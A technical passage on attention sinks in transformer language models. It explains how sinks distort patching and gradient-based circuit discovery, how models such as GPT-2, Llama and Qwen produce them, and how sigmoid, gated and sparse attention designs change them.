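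Suppose a head gives the sink 90% of its attention on the clean prompt and 99% on the corrupted one, while $m$ stays the same. The head would look like a typical sink head in both attention maps, but the length of the other tokens' contribution falls by 90%, from 0.10 to 0.01 times the length of $m$. If a later component reads that contribution, patching the edge from the head to that component can change the model's output.

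The head's incoming edges behave differently depending on which input they feed:

- An edge into the query can change $a$, so it can switch the head between idle and active.
- An edge into the key at a content token can do the same by making that token a better match.
- An edge into the key or value at the first position has no effect when the prompts share their first token.
- An edge into the value at another position changes what the head moves, scaled down by that position's attention weight.

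If a content token gets 5% of the attention, a change in its value is scaled to one-twentieth of its size in the head's output. A fixed threshold may then discard the edge, even though the head transmits the information.

### Heads that attend to BOS in an addition circuit

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) reports live edges into such heads in a circuit for off-by-one addition. The prompts give worked examples whose answers are one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", and the model has to continue "3+3=" with 7. The matched prompts use ordinary addition, where the answer is 6.

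They ran path patching on Google's Gemma-2 9B with four worked examples per prompt. They first patched from each head to the logits and kept the ten heads that moved the logit difference by more than 2% of the gap between the two runs. Six of them attend from the last equals sign back to the answers in the worked examples. The other four are in the last two layers and attend mainly to the current token and BOS.

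Ye and colleagues next used the values of those four heads as the receiver and found that the six heads write into them. They call the four "consolidation heads" and hypothesize that they combine information from several sources to determine the answer. The patching results show only that heads with a large share of attention on BOS have active incoming and outgoing edges.

The formula above shows how this can happen even if the attention weights don't change. Suppose a consolidation head gives 60% of its attention to BOS and 40% to the current token on both prompts. The BOS contribution is the same in both runs. The current token's value contains what the six heads have just written there, so 40% of any change in that value reaches the output. The attention maps would be identical, and an experimenter who patched only queries and keys would find no effect.

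Ye and colleagues describe attention to BOS as an approximate no-op and note that the heads in their circuit usually attend to BOS at positions that have no causal role in the task. This fits the patching results, since a head's attention to BOS can have little effect while its attention to other positions produces the effect that patching measures. They also identified consolidation heads in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, but the two candidates in Mistral 7B had weaker effects and attended less clearly to the same positions.

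The 2% threshold also missed some heads. The initial circuit recovered 78.4% of the change in logit difference. A search that added one head at a time found six more, which raised this to 89%. One of them, head 40.0, attends to its own position at the equals sign on ordinary addition but not on the altered version. Its direct effect on the logits was only 1.26%, but adding it to the circuit recovered another 2.29 percentage points. Ye and colleagues think this head stops reinforcing the ordinary answer by attending elsewhere.

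### Saturated attention

Those experiments used real patches. Attribution patching replaces each patch with a gradient estimate, and a strong sink can make that estimate badly wrong.

Take a query that can attend to only two positions, a sink with a score of 5 and a content token with a score of 0. The content token receives

$$\frac{e^0}{e^0+e^5} = 0.0067$$

of the attention. If a patch raises its score by 6, its weight becomes $e^6/(e^6+e^5) = 0.731$, an increase of 0.724. The gradient of a softmax weight $A$ with respect to its own score is $A(1-A)$, here 0.0066. Multiplying by 6 gives a predicted increase of 0.040, too small by a factor of 18.

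The softmax is saturated at this point: one weight is so close to 1 that small changes in the attention scores barely affect it. A gradient measures only the effect of small changes, so it doesn't reflect that a larger one would turn the head on. The edge that supplies the larger change therefore gets an attribution score near zero, and a search that keeps only the highest-scoring edges leaves it out. This is a false negative, because actually patching the edge would have a large effect.

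A head that is active on the clean prompt can also give a false negative if nearly all its attention is on the content token. In the table, the sink's score stays at 5 and the gradient comes from the clean run.

| Content score, clean to corrupted | Real change in weight | Gradient at the clean run | Average of five gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | +0.724 | +0.040 | +0.598 |
| 6 to 0 | −0.724 | −1.180 | −0.826 |
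| 11 to 0 | −0.991 | −0.027 | −0.982 |

The first two rows use the same pair of runs with their roles swapped. Taking the gradient at one run misses almost all of the effect, while taking it at the other overstates it by 63% and predicts a negative attention weight. An attribution score can therefore depend heavily on which prompt the experimenter treats as clean.

### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár and colleagues found this failure in practice. They measured the real effect of patching each query, key, value and head output in Pythia-12B and compared the resulting ranking with the one from attribution patching. On a prompt about which country a city is in, many nodes with large real effects ranked low in the estimates. These were mostly queries and keys, and many of them changed the attention weights considerably when patched, as expected if saturation caused the error.

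Their correction computes the softmax exactly and uses a gradient only for the rest of the model. For a query, the method combines the query from the corrupted run with the keys from the clean run and calculates the resulting attention weights. The estimated effect is

$$\big(A^{\text{patched}} - A^{\text{clean}}\big)^\top \nabla_A \mathcal{L}$$

where $\nabla_A \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the attention weights. In the worked example, the first factor contains the true change of 0.724.

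For keys, a direct calculation would have to rebuild the whole attention matrix once for each key. A shortcut exists because changing one key changes only one score in each row. If the score rises by $\delta$ and the old weight is $A$, the new weight is

$$A' = \frac{A e^{\delta}}{1 - A + A e^{\delta}}$$

and all the other weights in the row shrink by the same factor. With $A = 0.0067$ and $\delta = 6$, this gives 0.731 again. Kramár and colleagues report that the corrections for all queries and keys together cost less than two extra forward passes.

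The full method, AtP\*, also deals with cancellation. If a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small error in either can make the estimated total far too small. AtP\* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time to break up the cancellation, then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This requires an extra backward pass per layer. For attention components on the city prompt, most of the improvement came from the softmax correction. The cancellation step also helped less in averages over many prompts, because different prompts produce different cancellations.

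The softmax correction covers only the queries and keys that feed a softmax directly. If an earlier head affects the answer by changing a later head's query, the estimate for the earlier head's output still uses a gradient through the later softmax. Estimates for edges need their own version of the correction, in which the experimenter adds the sender's change to the receiver's query or key and recomputes the receiver's attention. Haklay and colleagues did this for attention links in their position-specific circuits but didn't test how much the recomputation contributed to their results.

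### Averaging gradients between two prompts

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address the same problem by taking gradients at several points. Their method blends the token embeddings of the corrupted and clean prompts, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. With $m$ blends, the score of an edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v \mathcal{L}\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\Big)$$

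where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sender's clean and corrupted outputs and $x$ and $x'$ are the two prompts' embeddings. If the gradient is flat at the clean prompt but steep somewhere along the way, the average includes the steep part. They use $m=5$.

The last column of the table above shows this average applied to the worked example, assuming that the attention score changes in a straight line. Averaging five gradients recovers 83% of the change in the first row and overshoots it by 14% in the second. Blending embeddings doesn't guarantee a straight line, because the score in a deep layer can jump between two blends, and five points may miss the jump.

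The method also permits metrics that plain attribution patching can't use, such as KL divergence from the clean output. KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero on the clean run, so its gradient there is zero for every edge. The gradient is usually nonzero on the other blends.

Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that averaged gradients produced circuits at least as faithful as those from a single gradient. Circuits chosen by actually patching individual edges sometimes did better than either. They also warn that circuits with similar components can differ in faithfulness, so overlap with a known circuit is a poor test of an estimate. In the benchmark that Brunello and colleagues cite, averaging greatly improved the circuit for Qwen2.5 but not for GPT-2. Neither result shows how much of the gain came from saturated sinks.

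Hanna and colleagues did not compare their method with AtP\*, which had no public implementation at the time. In principle, the two methods correct different errors. AtP\* is exact for one softmax and uses a single gradient for everything after it, whereas averaging improves the estimate through the whole model but is approximate everywhere. Neither method helps at the first position when both prompts start with the same token. Blending two identical embeddings gives the same embedding, so the state at that position stays the same along the entire path and its score remains zero.

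A search without corrupted prompts avoids that zero. Zhang and colleagues rank components by weight gradients, which can be nonzero at any position. For each attention head, though, they score only the value and output matrices, not the query and key matrices that determine when attention leaves the sink.

### Blocking an attention link

An experimenter can also block the attention link between two positions, instead of patching a component, by setting the link's score to minus infinity. The remaining weights in the row still sum to one, so they all rise. For example, if a query's attention weights are 0.6 on the sink, 0.3 on a content token and 0.1 on all other tokens combined, blocking the link to the sink raises the last two to 0.75 and 0.25.

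| Intervention | Sink | Content | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Block the content link before the softmax | 0.857 | 0 | 0.143 |
| Set the content weight to zero after the softmax | 0.600 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Block the sink before the softmax | 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 |

Blocking the content link removes the content and also moves attention to other places. To separate the two effects, let $b$ be the weight of the blocked position, $v_b$ its value, and $m_b$ the weighted average of the remaining values. The head's output changes from $b\,v_b + (1-b)\,m_b$ to $m_b$, so the change is

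$$-\,b\,v_b + b\,m_b$$

The first term is the information removed, and the second is the effect of the moved attention. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax produces only the first term, but it leaves an attention row that sums to 0.7, which the head never has in normal operation.

The second term is small if the sink absorbs most of the freed attention. If the value vector has length 0.05 at the sink and 1 elsewhere, blocking the content link removes a vector of length 0.3 and adds one of length at most 0.056. Blocking a content link is a cleaner test in a head with a sink, because without one, ordinary tokens would absorb the freed attention and the added vector could be as long as the removed one.

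Blocking the sink has the opposite problem. It removes a vector of length 0.03 and can add one of length 0.6. The effect is more extreme in an idle head with weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Blocking its sink raises the other two weights to 0.5 each, so a head that wrote almost nothing now writes up to 50 times as much from those tokens. This new output may lower the model's performance, and the experimenter could easily mistake the drop for evidence that the head, or its link to the sink, was important.

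In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) make the same general point about a related intervention, in which they remove parts of the residual stream to find out what caused a head to attend to a particular token. They argue that one has to judge each removal on the full row of attention weights, not just on that token's score, because the softmax couples all the weights in a row.

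### Signals that keep attention on the sink

Their method builds on earlier work on GPT-2 small that was designed to avoid sinks. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) broke each attention score into contributions from separate directions in the residual stream, using the singular vectors of the matrix that combines a head's query and key weights. For a given pair of tokens, a few directions often accounted for most of the score, so an earlier head that writes strongly in those directions is a likely sender.

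They traced only cases where a head gave more than 50% of its attention to one token, and excluded the first token because they regarded attention there as a sign that the head had nothing to change. This keeps sinks from filling the circuit with irrelevant edges. It also leaves out any head that gives 60% of its attention to the sink and 30% to a name, even if later components read the name from that head's output.

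*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) developed the approach into a search for the smallest set of signals that causes a head to attend to a token. The paper's conference poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, reports that the search also found "control signals" responsible for sinks on the name task. These signals were at the token that receives the attention in GPT-2 and at the token that attends in Gemma-2 2B.

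If two prompts have the same first token, patching can't detect the GPT-2 signals, because they are at the first position and are the same in both prompts. The Gemma signals are at later positions, where the text can differ, so patching can detect them if they differ between the prompts. The same experiment could therefore find the edges that control a sink in Gemma but miss them in GPT-2.

The 2025 method replaced the softmax with a linear measure, the token's score minus the average score of all the other tokens. This measure can understate the effect of a sink that takes nearly all the attention, because it averages the sink's score with those of many other tokens. Suppose a content token has a score of 6, the sink 5, and eight other tokens 0 each. The content token gets 72% of the attention, and the linear measure is $6 - 5/9 = 5.4$. If the sink's score rises to 12, the content token's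 share falls to 0.2%, but the linear measure only falls to 4.7.

Franco and colleagues say that the linear measure added spurious components to the traces. Their newer method uses averaged gradients of the real attention weight. It removes the highest-scoring signals one at a time, recomputing the attention after each removal, until the weight drops below a threshold. For the name task in Gemma-2 2B, the average trace shrank from 688 components and 7,086 edges to 87 components and 215 edges. The newer method also pairs components with directions differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of handling the softmax correctly.

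Cancedda found signals of this kind with another method in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*. He divided the directions in the vocabulary embeddings into bands by singular value and suppressed some bands inside the model. The band with the smallest singular values was responsible for sinks. The model's loss could stay low even when he removed large parts of the spectrum, as long as he kept the sink signals. Removing only the sink directions would test the sink more narrowly than deleting the BOS token, but it would still free attention in every head that uses the signal, so the arithmetic for blocking a sink applies here too.

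### Practical checks

The following checks address the errors described above. Some have published support, and others follow from the arithmetic.

| Check | Error it can reveal | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| List the positions where the two prompts' tokens first differ | A guaranteed zero that looks like a finding | Arithmetic |
| Repeat the test with a different first token in both prompts | A result that depends on one particular sink | Published for the sink itself in GPT-2 (Ran-Milo and colleagues); arithmetic for edge scores |
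| Patch queries, keys and values separately | A live input hidden by an unchanged attention map | Published (Kramár and colleagues; Ye and colleagues) |
| Compare zero, mean and resample ablation | A constant contribution, or damage from an unusual value | Published (Ye and colleagues) |
| Confirm gradient scores with real patches | False positives, and some false negatives | Published (Kramár and colleagues) |
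| Block links with and without renormalising | An effect of moved attention | Arithmetic; Franco and colleagues support judging the full row |

To test whether an edge depends on the attention sink, one could run the experiment once with BOS at the start of both prompts and once with a line break there, keeping the number of tokens the same. If the edge's score changes substantially while the model still performs the task well, the edge depends on the sink. The first token has to change in both prompts together, because changing it in only one makes the first position differ between the runs. That difference brings the sink into the patch but also changes every head that reads it.

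Even if we patch the three inputs separately, the choice of prompts can hide the effect of one of them. Kramár and colleagues point out that patching a head's query has a negligible effect if the query doesn't differ between the two prompts. They therefore also patch the head's output, which can reveal the head's role when patching the query cannot.

Ye and colleagues got the same result from three kinds of ablation. With 16 worked examples per prompt, Gemma-2 9B got 86% of the altered sums right. Disabling the six heads that carry the extra step reduced this to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. This happened whether the replacement was zero, a mean or the value from the matched prompt. The agreement is reassuring, but the mean came from ordinary-addition prompts and so contained much the same information as the matched values. Accuracy was also 0% in all three cases, so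 it can't show whether the effects differed in size.

Real patches of the highest-scoring edges expose false positives, but they can't recover an edge that the estimate ranked near the bottom. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch random subsets of the remaining components. Comparing subsets with and without a given component gives a statistical upper limit on the effect of anything the estimate missed. An experimenter who suspects saturation could use some of these extra patches on the queries and keys of heads with most of their attention on the sink, since the arithmetic implies that gradient estimates will often fail there.

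## How architecture shapes the sink

Sinks look similar on the attention maps of different language models, but they arise from different parts of those models, and those parts determine which interventions weaken the sink. Some newer designs let a head write nothing without attending to a sink, which changes what an attention map or a patch can show.

### The query bias in GPT-2

GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector, called a bias, to every query and every key. If $x_t$ is the normalised residual stream at position $t$, then

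$$q_t = W_Q x_t + b_Q, \qquad k_s = W_K x_s + b_K$$

Multiplying these out gives the attention score, before scaling, as a sum of four terms:

$$q_t \cdot k_s = (W_Q x_t)^\top W_K x_s + (W_Q x_t)^\top b_K + b_Q^\top W_K x_s + b_Q^\top b_K$$

The second and fourth terms don't depend on $s$. They raise every score in a row equally, so the softmax cancels them. The first term compares the content of the two positions. The third term,

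$$\Delta_s = b_Q^\top W_K x_s$$

depends only on the position that receives the attention, so it shifts that position's score by the same amount for every query. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that $\Delta$ is much larger at the first position than at the others, across heads in most of the deeper layers.

The softmax exponentiates attention scores, so a moderate lead has a large effect. If the first of 40 positions has a scaled score 4 higher than the others, which are all equal, it receives $e^4/(e^4+39)$, or 58%, of the attention.

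An edge into the head's query changes $x_t$, which doesn't appear in $\Delta_s$. For such an edge, $\Delta_1$ is a fixed threshold that the match between the query and a content token must overcome before attention leaves the sink.

The bias also makes "zero the query" ambiguous. Setting the whole query vector to zero makes every score zero, so the head attends uniformly. Setting only the input to $W_Q$ to zero leaves $b_Q$ in place, so the scores differ only by $\Delta_s$ and the head attends to the sink.

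### From a position vector to massive activations

The large $\Delta_1$ comes from the position vector $p_1$ that GPT-2 adds to the first token's embedding. The first layer's MLP transforms this vector, and Ran-Milo and colleagues call the result the effective positional encoding:

$$\mathrm{EPE}_1 = \mathrm{MLP}(p_1) + p_1$$

Most of the vector's 768 coordinates are close to zero, but Ran-Milo and colleagues identify three (138, 378 and 447) that are extremely large. The vector $b_Q^\top W_K$ also has unusually large entries at these coordinates in almost all layers, so multiplying the two vectors produces a large $\Delta_1$ in many heads.

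The formula for $\mathrm{EPE}_1$ leaves out the token embedding, the first layer's attention and its normalisation. With the token embedding included, it still matches the position signal leaving the MLP with a cosine similarity above 0.99. For the complete first layer, the median similarity is 0.76, so the formula only roughly describes the layer.

Ran-Milo and colleagues then disrupted each part of this mechanism on 300 texts, 100 each of ordinary English, mathematics problems and code. The figures are average attention to the first position, measured as before.

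| Intervention | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero in every layer | 0.251 |
| Replace the first position vector with the second | 0.017 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Skip all MLPs | 0.283 |
| Swap $\mathrm{EPE}_1$ and $\mathrm{EPE}_2$ in the first MLP's output | 0.035 |
| Swap $p_1$ and $p_2$ in the first MLP's output | 0.557 |
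| Set the key weights at the three large coordinates to zero | 0.367 |
| Set the key weights at three random coordinates to zero | 0.563 |

Uniform attention over each text's 40 tokens would give the first position 0.034. Replacing the first position vector or swapping the processed signals therefore removes the preference for that position completely. Removing the query bias leaves attention to it at more than seven times the uniform level, so other factors also draw attention there. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge these secondary factors but haven't identified them.

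The swap of raw position vectors is a weaker control than it appears. Each swap takes the component of the MLP's output along the chosen direction and moves it to the other position. The MLP's output lies largely along $\mathrm{EPE}_1$ but may contain little of $p_1$, so the raw position swap might change almost nothing. Moving an equally long vector in an unrelated direction would be a more convincing control.

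Models can form sinks without the learned position vectors that GPT-2 uses. Gu and colleagues trained models of about 60 million parameters with different position encodings. The sink rate was 33% with learned position vectors, 18% with rotary encoding, and 20% with no explicit position encoding. Removing position vectors from a trained GPT-2 weakens its sink because the mechanism behind it uses them, but a model trained without them can learn another mechanism.

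### Key direction in Llama models

Llama models have no query bias and no position vectors. Gu and colleagues looked at how Llama-3-8B produces high scores at the first position by writing each score as

$$q_t \cdot k_s = \lVert q_t\rVert\,\lVert k_s\rVert \cos\theta_{t,s}$$

From about the second layer onwards, the hidden state at the first position is far longer than the others, but its key is unusually short. Its attention score is still high because the key points in nearly the same direction as most queries. For example, a key of length 0.4 that has a cosine of 0.8 with the query gives a higher score than a key of length 1 with a cosine of 0.1.

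Massive activations help produce this direction. Normalisation divides a hidden state by its overall size before it enters an attention head. A few huge coordinates stay large while the rest shrink towards zero, so the key depends almost entirely on those few.

The first key can attract every query only if the queries have something in common. In GPT-2, the query bias provides this. Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest that other models could get the same effect from the part of $W_Q$ that reads a constant feature. If every state is a shared vector $\mu$ plus a part specific to the token, the score contains the term

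$$(W_Q\mu)^\top W_K x_s$$

which, like $\Delta_s$, is the same for every query. An experimenter could test this by subtracting $\mu$ from the input to the queries and checking whether the sink weakens.

### How a model finds the first position

*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces how Llama models distinguish the first position without a position vector. The causal mask is enough because it lets the first position attend only to itself. Each head's output there is therefore a single value vector, while at later positions it is an average of several.

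Averaging makes vectors shorter. Suppose that all value vectors have length 1, that they share a common direction with cosine $\alpha$, and that they otherwise point in random directions. With attention weights $p_i$, the expected squared length of the average is

$$\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

The first position has only one attention weight, which is 1, so the expression equals 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and uniform attention over four positions, the expression falls to 0.44. In Llama-3.1-8B without a BOS token, the average length of the first layer's attention output falls from 0.87 at the first position to 0.82 at the second and 0.59 at position 64 (counting from zero).

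The drop from 0.87 to 0.82 is small, so length alone would be a poor way to tell the first position from the second. Peng and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues, who found that a token in the middle of the text becomes a sink if it is either prevented from attending to earlier tokens or given a higher variance in its attention output. Making its hidden state longer isn't enough.

The MLPs of the first two layers then amplify the difference. After the second layer, the first position's hidden state is very large and points in nearly the same direction whatever the first token is.

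This state is hard to change by patching. If $\delta_\perp$ is the part of a small change at right angles to the state $x$, and $r(x)$ is the root mean square of the state's coordinates, normalisation turns the change into approximately

$$\frac{\delta_\perp}{r(x)}$$

Peng and colleagues use this formula to explain why the direction stays stable during training, but it also applies to a patch. If $r(x)$ is 100 times larger at the sink than at an ordinary token, the same change from a sender has one-hundredth of the effect on what later heads read there. Edges into the sink position can therefore appear to have no effect even when the two prompts begin with different tokens.

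Massive activations are common at sinks but not necessary for them. Peng and colleagues trained a model that reserved 16 residual-stream coordinates for the first position. Its sink rate was about 71%, compared with 54% for an ordinary model, although its hidden states were much smaller. An experimenter who looks only for massive activations would miss such a sink.

### Removing BOS, one layer at a time

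Peng and colleagues describe as incomplete the earlier view, which they attribute to Gu and colleagues, that removing the BOS token leaves the sink largely intact. A sink rate for the whole model hides differences between layers. They therefore report averages that start from successively later layers, and the differences between these averages give the sink rate of each early layer:

| Model | BOS token | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
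|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Yes | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | No | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 37% | 99% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In these models, the BOS embedding produces the sink in the first two layers, and the causal-mask mechanism produces it from the third layer on. Omitting BOS therefore changes how nearly every head in the second layer distributes its attention. If a circuit includes a previous-token head in one of the first two layers, its edges may behave differently with and without BOS, even though the model's overall sink rate barely changes.

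In Mistral-7B-v0.3, by contrast, the sink rate fell from 87.45% to 1.87% without BOS, and later layers didn't restore the sink. The loss on texts of up to 64 tokens still improved slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39, while in Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 2.66 to 2.79. Mistral can evidently predict short texts well without a sink at the first position, although sinks at later positions could have replaced it.

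Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to sliding-window attention, in which a token can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens. They argue that Mistral never learned to build a sink from position alone because BOS drops out of reach in long texts. This explanation is doubtful for the model they tested because version 0.3, as released, doesn't use a sliding window, although Mistral's first 7B model did. Gu and colleagues also found that small models with a sufficiently large sliding window still form a sink at the first position, for the tokens that can reach it.

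The same experiments show that an accidental second BOS token does little damage to Llama-3.1-8B's predictions, even if it divides the sink's attention between two positions. One extra copy raised the loss from 2.66 to 2.68, and a total of eight copies raised it to 2.93.

### Qwen3-4B and training without BOS

Qwen models don't use a BOS token, so the first position contains an ordinary word. Qwen3-4B still forms a sink there, but in much later layers than the Llama models do. The averages that Peng and colleagues report imply a sink rate of about 2% in layers 2 and 3, 24% in layers 4 to 7, and 85% from layer 8 onwards, with layers numbered from zero. The increase coincides with a sharp rise in the size of the first position's hidden state.

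In the first several layers of Qwen3-4B, the first word of a prompt is an ordinary token that heads can read for its content. Patching that position in an early layer tests the effect of the word, while patching it in a late layer also affects the sink.

Sinks form faster during training when sequences begin with a BOS token. Peng and colleagues trained two models of about 1.4 billion parameters that differed only in whether sequences began with BOS. After 20 billion tokens, the sink rate was 36% with BOS and 10% without it. After 100 billion, it was 77% with BOS and 80% without it. They argue that without BOS, the first position must also predict the next word from the current one, and that this harder task interferes with learning the sink. The two models performed about equally well on downstream tests.

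### Four ways to write nothing without a sink

In ordinary attention, a head must attend to a position with a small value vector in order to add almost nothing to the output. Several designs remove this requirement. In the table, $z_{t,s}$ is the scaled attention score, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate.

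| Design | Head's output before $W_O$ | How the head can write nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | $\sum_s A_{t,s}\,v_s$ | Attend to a position with a small value |
| Unnormalised sigmoid | $\sum_s \sigma(z_{t,s})\,v_s$ | Make every score strongly negative |
| Learned sink term | $\sum_s \dfrac{e^{z_{t,s}}}{e^{b}+\sum_u e^{z_{t,u}}}\,v_s$ | Leave the weight on the learned number $b$ |
| Output gate | $\sigma(W_G x_t) \odot \sum_s A_{t,s}\,v_s$ | Close the gate |
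| Sparse post-training | $\sum_s G_{t,s}\,A_{t,s}\,v_s$ with $G_{t,s} = 0$ or $1$ | Switch off every attention link |

All four alternatives still let a head be idle on some inputs and active on others. They differ in where the idle state appears and which interventions can affect it.

### Unnormalised sigmoid attention

Sigmoid attention calculates each weight from its own score and doesn't divide by the total, so the weights don't have to sum to one. Gu and colleagues compared it with softmax attention at two model sizes. They also tested a sigmoid version that does divide by the total.

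| Model | Attention | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 60 million parameters | Softmax | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| About 60 million parameters | Sigmoid, normalised | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| About 60 million parameters | Sigmoid, unnormalised | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| 1 billion parameters | Softmax | 45.11% | 3.07 |
| 1 billion parameters | Sigmoid, unnormalised | 2.46% | 3.10 |

The normalised version shows that the sink depends on the normalisation, not on the sigmoid. This agrees with Ran-Milo's proof that attention can solve a particular task without a sink if its weights don't have to sum to one. The unnormalised models also had no massive activations. Gu and colleagues tested no models above 1 billion parameters, and the larger sigmoid model had a slightly higher loss than its softmax counterpart.

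Dividing each unnormalised weight by its row's total lets the usual metric apply, but it also makes an idle head look active. If a head gives each of 64 tokens a weight of 0.001, it writes almost nothing, yet after rescaling it appears to attend uniformly. Interpreting these maps therefore requires the total weight in each row as well as its distribution.

Blocking an attention link is a cleaner test with sigmoid attention than with softmax, because the other weights in the row don't change. Zeroing a query is a worse test, because a score of zero gives every token a sigmoid weight of 0.5. With 64 tokens, the head would write half the sum of the value vectors, which is 32 times the average that the equivalent softmax head would write.

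Gradient estimates fail just as they do with a softmax sink, because a softmax over two positions is a sigmoid of the difference between their scores. Removing the sink therefore doesn't prevent false negatives in attribution patching.

### A learned term in the softmax

The softmax can also keep its normalisation if one of the items sharing the weight isn't a token. Gu and colleagues gave each head a learned key $k^*$ whose value was fixed at zero:

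$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\exp(q_t \cdot k^*/\sqrt{d}) + \sum_{u\le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d})}$$

In small models with a learned key, the sink moved completely from the first token to that key. The sink rate was 73.34% at the learned key and fell from 18.18% to zero at the first token. The loss was 3.72, compared with 3.73 for the ordinary model, and massive activations didn't form.

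The learned key needed a small value vector to act as the sink. Gu and colleagues also tried fixed values other than zero. When they gave the key a long value vector, its sink rate dropped to 1.51% and the sink returned to the first token, at 25.88%. The model apparently couldn't use a key as a sink if attending to it added a large vector to the output. A learned bias added only to the values, with no extra key, left the sink at the first token.

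OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released with open weights in 2025, use a simpler version. Each head has one learned number $b$, and the denominator contains $e^b$ in place of the term with $k^*$. Because $b$ doesn't depend on the query, an edge into the query can make the head idle only by lowering the scores of the real tokens. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, from the same year, also has a learned sink term.

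Idle attention in these models goes to a learned term that has no column on the attention map. If this term has a score of $b = 5$ and a query can attend to two tokens with scores of 0, each token receives 0.7% of the weight and the learned term receives the remaining 98.7%. If the plotting software rescales the row to sum to one, each token appears to receive 50%. The safest approach is to keep the original weights and plot the learned term's share as an extra column.

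Resample patching can't test the learned term, because the term is a parameter with the same value on every prompt. An experimenter can remove it by setting $e^b$ to zero, but this has the same side effects as blocking an ordinary sink. Lowering $b$ in steps would show when the head starts to write something and whether that output affects the prediction.

gpt-oss may still have a sink at the first token despite Gu and colleagues' result, because their models were far smaller and trained on much less text. A measurement on gpt-oss should report the weight on both the learned term and the first token.

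### Gated attention

Qiu and colleagues proposed gated attention in 2025. The head computes ordinary softmax attention, then scales each coordinate of the output by a sigmoid gate that depends on the residual stream at the current position. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released the same year, uses this design in its softmax attention layers, which make up a quarter of the model's layers.

Peng and colleagues compared gated and ordinary models of about 1.4 billion parameters. They enlarged the ordinary model's MLPs so that both had about the same number of parameters. The last column is average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests.

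| Training tokens | Attention | Sink rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | Ordinary | 54.11% | 52.26% |
| 20 billion | Gated | 0.51% | 54.55% |
| 100 billion | Ordinary | 85.57% | 61.58% |
| 100 billion | Gated | 2.37% | 61.56% |

The gate nearly eliminates the first-position sink at both training lengths, but its advantage in average accuracy across five tests disappears with more training. On a sixth test, LAMBADA, which measures how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, the gated model was still 2.3 points ahead after 100 billion tokens.

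These results also complicate the same paper's claim that earlier sink formation improves performance. The gated model had almost no sink after 20 billion tokens and did about as well as the model with reserved coordinates, which had the strongest sink. A sink may help an ordinary model train, but it is not the only way to get that benefit.

In an ordinary model, an attention map can make a head look idle because most of its weight is on the sink, even though it transmits information with the rest. Gating can cause the opposite problem, where a head puts 90% of its weight on a name but writes nothing because its gate is closed. Contribution scores for gated models therefore need to include the gate, for example by multiplying each value vector by the attention weight and the gate before measuring its length.

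A gated head also has a fourth input to patch, the gate, in addition to the query, key and value. An experiment limited to the other three would miss a sender that switches the head on through its gate. In the Hugging Face code for Qwen3-Next, a single matrix produces both the query and the gate, so an experimenter has to split its output to patch only one of them.

The gate may not completely replace the sink, because it reads only the current position, while the softmax compares the current query with every earlier key. An induction head should write nothing if the current token hasn't appeared before, but the gate can't detect this unless an earlier head has already written that information at the current position. Without that information, the induction head still needs a sink when nothing matches. If earlier heads do supply it, the edges from those heads to the gates of induction heads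 would be a good target for path patching.

### Sparse post-training

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, fine-tuned existing models to use as few attention links as possible. They gave every link a random switch whose probability of being open depends on its query and key:

$$G_{t,s} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_t \cdot k_s)\big)$$

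Training minimised the expected number of open links while keeping the loss close to the original model's. GPT-2 small ended with 0.22% of its links open and a loss of about 3.50, up from 3.48. If that percentage is of the 2,080 links that the causal mask allows in a 64-token text, each head uses about five on average. OLMo-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, kept 0.44% of its links open.

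The fine-tuned GPT-2 attends to the first token mainly in layers 0 to 2, counting from zero. The share of attention on that token drops sharply after layer 2 and is about zero from layer 5 onwards. In the original model, the share rises after the early layers and remains high. Draye and colleagues report 300 test texts in one place and 50 in another.

These switches allow a head to close every link and write nothing, and training penalises links to the sink as much as any others. But the underlying softmax can still have a sink when the switch to it is closed. Suppose a head with 64 dimensions has a raw score of −8 for the first token and −40 for each of 39 others. The switch to the first token is open with a probability of 0.0003. Dividing the scores by √64 gives −1 and −5, so the softmax still gives the first token 58% of its weight. This would keep the other tokens' weights low even when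 the link to the first token is closed. To rule this out, one would have to measure attention before applying the switches.

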